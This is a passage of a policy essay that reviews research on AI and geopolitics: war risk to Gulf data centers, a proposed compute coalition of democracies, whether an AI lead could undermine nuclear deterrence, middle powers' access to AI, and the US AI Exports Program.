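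The ranking that puts the UAE first does not account for any of this, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled two war scenarios. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance adds 0.5% of capital spending a year. An Emirati data center is then worth 1.7% less than an American one. In the prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, the same costs rise by 20%, and insurance adds 1% a year, which puts the UAE 7.8% behind the United States and in sixth place.

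Even the second scenario may be too mild. According to an estimate cited in the paper, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. An owner who insured the whole site at that price would pay far more than 1% a year. Insurance also would not help customers who lost their computing service, or a government that relied on it.

Supporters of the deals could reply that wars end and data centers last for many years, which is a reasonable argument for building some capacity in the Gulf but not for concentrating it there. Some people had expected large investments in American AI to secure Washington's protection for the Gulf states, but the American data centers there did not keep those states safe and became targets themselves.

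### A coalition of democracies

*The Compute Coalition* proposes spreading data centers across democratic countries. The United States cannot host them all, because its grid lacks capacity, voters increasingly oppose new sites and some other countries require companies to process data locally. The Gulf is too small to make up the difference. Its states together generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States.

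The coalition would be a loose network with no formal organization. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia sunshine. Members would approve one another's investments quickly, share rules on reporting AI incidents and work together on safety research and critical minerals. Washington could also give them better access to chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, but on terms negotiated with them.

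Domestically, the paper recommends that governments shorten the wait for power and stop subsidizing a profitable industry. One simple measure is to charge developers for a place in the grid queue. Industry insiders report that developers drop two-thirds of data center power requests when they have to pay. Texas lets new power plants connect before it has finished upgrading its transmission lines. Projects there are connected in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

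Allies may not trust the United States, which is a good reason to hesitate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this worry understandable but reply that American technology, capital and leadership are indispensable. Allies might therefore have to join, but this doesn't show that they would be safe if they did. The researchers themselves warn that a foreign provider could restrict a country's access to compute in a crisis. Hosting a data center at home reduces this risk, but the country still needs foreign chips and regular software updates.

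The July rule also makes the offer less attractive. The UAE, an autocracy, received the same export category as close allies without joining any coalition or accepting its standards. Democracies that took on shared obligations would want a more dependable benefit in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips that a later president could not easily withdraw, and a loose network cannot provide one.

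## How much power an AI lead gives over other states

Arguments over chip exports and data centers depend partly on how much power a lead in AI would bring. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race whose winner would gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for tight control of chips, went further, claiming that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib wrote in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that if he is right, the first nuclear power to build such a system would soon be the only nuclear power left, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

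Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will give any state this much power over a nuclear-armed rival. They explained why in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, August 2025) and in a March 2026 podcast interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

### Why nuclear weapons limit an AI lead

Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an adversary that an attack would do it more harm than good. It depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. As long as both sides have this capability, starting a nuclear war is suicidal.

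Winter-Levy draws on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who thought disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow on matters Russian leaders consider vital. The United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot make it do much.

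Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, even on the weapons themselves. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts how Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers in 2025, although Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear powers generally do not threaten nuclear war over proxy conflicts, so a country with much better AI could expect to win more of them. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Winter-Levy's argument allows for this, since he claims only that there is an upper limit on coercion between nuclear powers, and that limit does not cover countries without nuclear weapons.

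To remove the limit, a state would have to defeat its rival's second strike. It could attempt a splendid first strike, a nuclear attack that destroys all of an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use any. It could also disable the networks that carry the rival's launch orders, or build missile defenses able to stop the rival's retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help with all three, but that each would remain extremely hard.

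### Finding every submarine

Submarines are the hardest target in a splendid first strike. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar is little use because seawater blocks electromagnetic waves. Only low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and growing ship traffic adds background noise. Engineers design propellers, hulls and machinery to be quiet, and nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

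AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals. A steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can pick up. Software might merge this evidence with sonar, intercepted messages and data from underwater drones. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the physics would remain "brutal". An attacker would need enormous numbers of drones, most of which can't operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some would have to work in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

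The defender would also respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where sensor networks can help protect them. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

During the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could not have destroyed the entire Soviet nuclear arsenal in a first strike. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could be catastrophic.

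Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which are easier to find with AI than submarines. Software can learn to recognize the launchers from photographs of military parades and then search satellite images much faster than human analysts can. That would greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard. But the defender can put netting over roads, build decoys or drive the launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

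An attacker would have to be nearly perfect to destroy every launcher, as a simple example (not Lalwani and Winter-Levy's) shows. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 37% (0.99^100). For a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each one.

Real attempts would not be independent, because a decoy that fools the tracking software once will probably fool it many times. In the extreme case, where all the attempts succeed or fail together, the attacker has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of facing an untouched arsenal. Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely but failure much worse. The calculation also treats the 99% as known, although no state can rehearse such an attack on the real targets.

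Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone attack on that basis. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because it covers four years and one country's leaders.

### Command networks and missile defense

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command centers. Some nuclear command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

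Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, though he is less certain about this than about submarines. Hackers would probably need lasting access to some of the world's best-protected systems, and if the other side detected the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack had begun. The hackers could test their malware only on a model of the target. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. Moscow built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to have been killed.

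Missile defenses would have less than 30 minutes to stop perhaps hundreds of missiles traveling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, which rivals would hide or falsify. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a smuggled bomb or Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

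### Damage limitation and cheaper weapons

Supporters of an approach called damage limitation think an attacker can benefit from destroying only part of an enemy's force, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and a government that expects to lose fewer can make more believable threats. Damage limitation has long been US policy, although most academics who study the subject think a small surviving force is enough to deter an attack.

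The size of the enemy's arsenal matters a great deal. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* argues that because North Korea lacks a secure second strike, attacks on its weapons, combined with even moderately effective missile defenses, could limit the harm it did in a war. The paper contrasts North Korea with Russia and China, which could overwhelm American defenses. If an attacker destroyed 90% of a 300-warhead arsenal, 30 warheads would remain. It is hard to imagine a president accepting that risk in peacetime, but one who believed the other side was about to fire might prefer facing 30 warheads to facing 300. The objection is therefore strongest in a crisis. Winter-Levy concedes that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question that technology cannot settle.

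Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that a state defending its arsenal can keep up. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

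Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

His own figures point to a smaller saving. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Some of it could, because a part such as a satellite's star tracker may sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile, before the defender had added any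 decoys.

Pimpale is more convincing about surveillance, because the radar satellites that look for submarine wakes could also track mobile launchers. A rival would then have to improve the protection of both at once. But the laser satellites need clear weather, and netting is cheap at today's prices. A large AI lead seems more likely to expose a small arsenal like North Korea's than to disarm Russia.

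### When AI outpaces a rival's defenses

Lalwani and Winter-Levy make an exception for rapid AI progress. A defender needs time to build decoys or change how it moves its launchers, so it would be temporarily vulnerable if AI gave an attacker new abilities faster than it could adapt. Better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects would be especially dangerous, because a rival might not notice the improvement, whereas it would probably notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean.

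Such windows would be more likely if AI began to improve itself. Some people expect self-improvement to take AI from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that such a fast change could alter the outlook for deterrence. Leicht and Singer warned in September 2026 that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI. Slow institutions would also hold back an attacker, which would have to test the technology and rewrite its military plans. Faster AI research could therefore shorten a rival's warning time without making a first strike easy.

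Fear of such a window could do harm even if no state ever became able to disarm another. Governments might build more warheads. They might also drive their launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would make accidents more likely. Pimpale adds that a state falling behind might sabotage its rival's AI training or attack its data centers.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy want governments to bring AI experts into nuclear policy, check command networks for weaknesses and keep arms control talks going. They also want officials to be careful about calling AI a weapon that their side must get first. These steps are cheap and make sense even if Pimpale is right about costs.

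### Countries without an AI lead

A nuclear arsenal does not protect a country from an AI supplier that cuts off service. France, India and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, yet Leicht and Winter-Levy count them among the middle powers, which do not lead in AI. In *The AI Divide* (February 2026), they write that the United States and China have 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine learning researchers. The two countries' advantage reinforces itself because compute makes models better, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute.

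Most middle powers get AI from foreign companies, and Washington could cut off American systems with export controls or sanctions. The damage would be limited today because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depend on the most advanced AI, but it will grow as more of them do. Hosting data centers at home only partly solves this, and domestic developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are behind the leaders. Job losses and AI-assisted cybercrime will reach these countries whether or not they share in the benefits.

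Leicht and Winter-Levy also write that AI capabilities, unlike weapons or energy, cannot be stockpiled. This is too strong, because anyone can download, run and modify the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release openly, as Lu and Winter-Levy had pointed out the year before. A country that runs such a model on its own chips cannot lose it overnight, although the model will become outdated.

*The AI Divide* offers middle powers three ways to keep their access to advanced AI:

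| Strategy | Closest example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning, or allying closely with one AI power | United Kingdom | The patron cuts off access or uses it to demand concessions |
| Hedging, or making both powers compete for business | Malaysia | The world splits into blocs |
| Sovereignty, or building leading models at home | France | Spending is too low to catch up |

In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards, an example of how an ally can use technology as leverage.

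Leicht and Winter-Levy advise middle powers, whichever strategy they choose, to protect their access to imported AI and to control something the United States and China cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the best example, because every advanced chip factory needs its machines and continuing help. South Korea and Japan have robotics and advanced manufacturing, and Germany has precision engineering. Data gives a country less lasting power, because the country may lose its leverage once it has sold the data.

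Leicht and Ball (2026) are more optimistic about middle powers in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. Leicht published this three days after *The AI Divide*, and the two views are compatible, since a country may use AI better than the country that built it. Adoption also looks more achievable than sovereignty because it does not require a middle power to match American spending on compute. But the more a country's hospitals and ministries rely on foreign AI, the more it stands to lose if the supplier cuts it off.

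### Advice to Washington

In *The Other AI Race* (July 2025), Lu and Winter-Levy looked at the competition for foreign customers. They feared that cheaper Chinese AI would win in much of the developing world even if American models remained better. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20–40% less than American ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4.

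Lu and Winter-Levy recommended that Washington concentrate on a few large markets, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and lend more to support sales there. The US Export-Import Bank authorized $8.4 billion in 2024, compared with the World Bank's $117.5 billion. They would ask buyers of American AI to secure their data centers and help with export controls, but would not demand a complete break with China. They wanted American companies to match each open Chinese model with one at least as good, but to think very carefully before releasing their most advanced models. They also wanted American officials to talk less about China and more about local problems.

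Two days after the article appeared, Trump ordered the creation of a program to promote AI exports. *America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 Institute for Progress report to which Winter-Levy contributed, gives nine recommendations for running it. For countries that are not close allies, the report favors cloud services run by American companies over direct chip sales. It also favors projects that match local demand. Microsoft and G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there were too few customers.

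Other recommendations would let buyers keep data in their own country and test American models for themselves. The contributors would require customer checks and measures against chip smuggling, and would let American companies apply alone as well as in groups. They would judge the program by how much customers used the data centers and whether they renewed their contracts.

The report recommends first funding markets where American companies are weak or face strong Chinese competition, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. India, a priority in 2025, is no longer on the list because Chinese companies are not major competitors there and American ones are already investing heavily. The program has to be selective because its two likely lenders have about $305 billion for all their work over six years, less than half of what the largest American cloud companies expect to invest in AI in 2026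 alone.

IFP recommends American-run cloud services partly because customers find them hard to leave and the provider can revoke access. *The AI Divide* had warned middle powers about this dependence three weeks earlier. Leicht and Winter-Levy proposed that Washington stop using AI access as an aggressive bargaining tool and promise lasting supply in trade deals. But a government that can cut off a customer cannot easily prove that it never will, and Britain's experience suggests that it might. Local data centers and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, reduce the risk of spying but do not prevent a cutoff.

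In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce called for proposals from groups of companies (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The call did not follow the advice to choose priority markets. Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* criticizes it for naming no target countries and for explaining its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. The first project that officials marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already do business. Public money buys little influence if the sale would have happened anyway. It could buy more in countries where China is a serious competitor, but their governments are also the most determined to keep buying from both sides.
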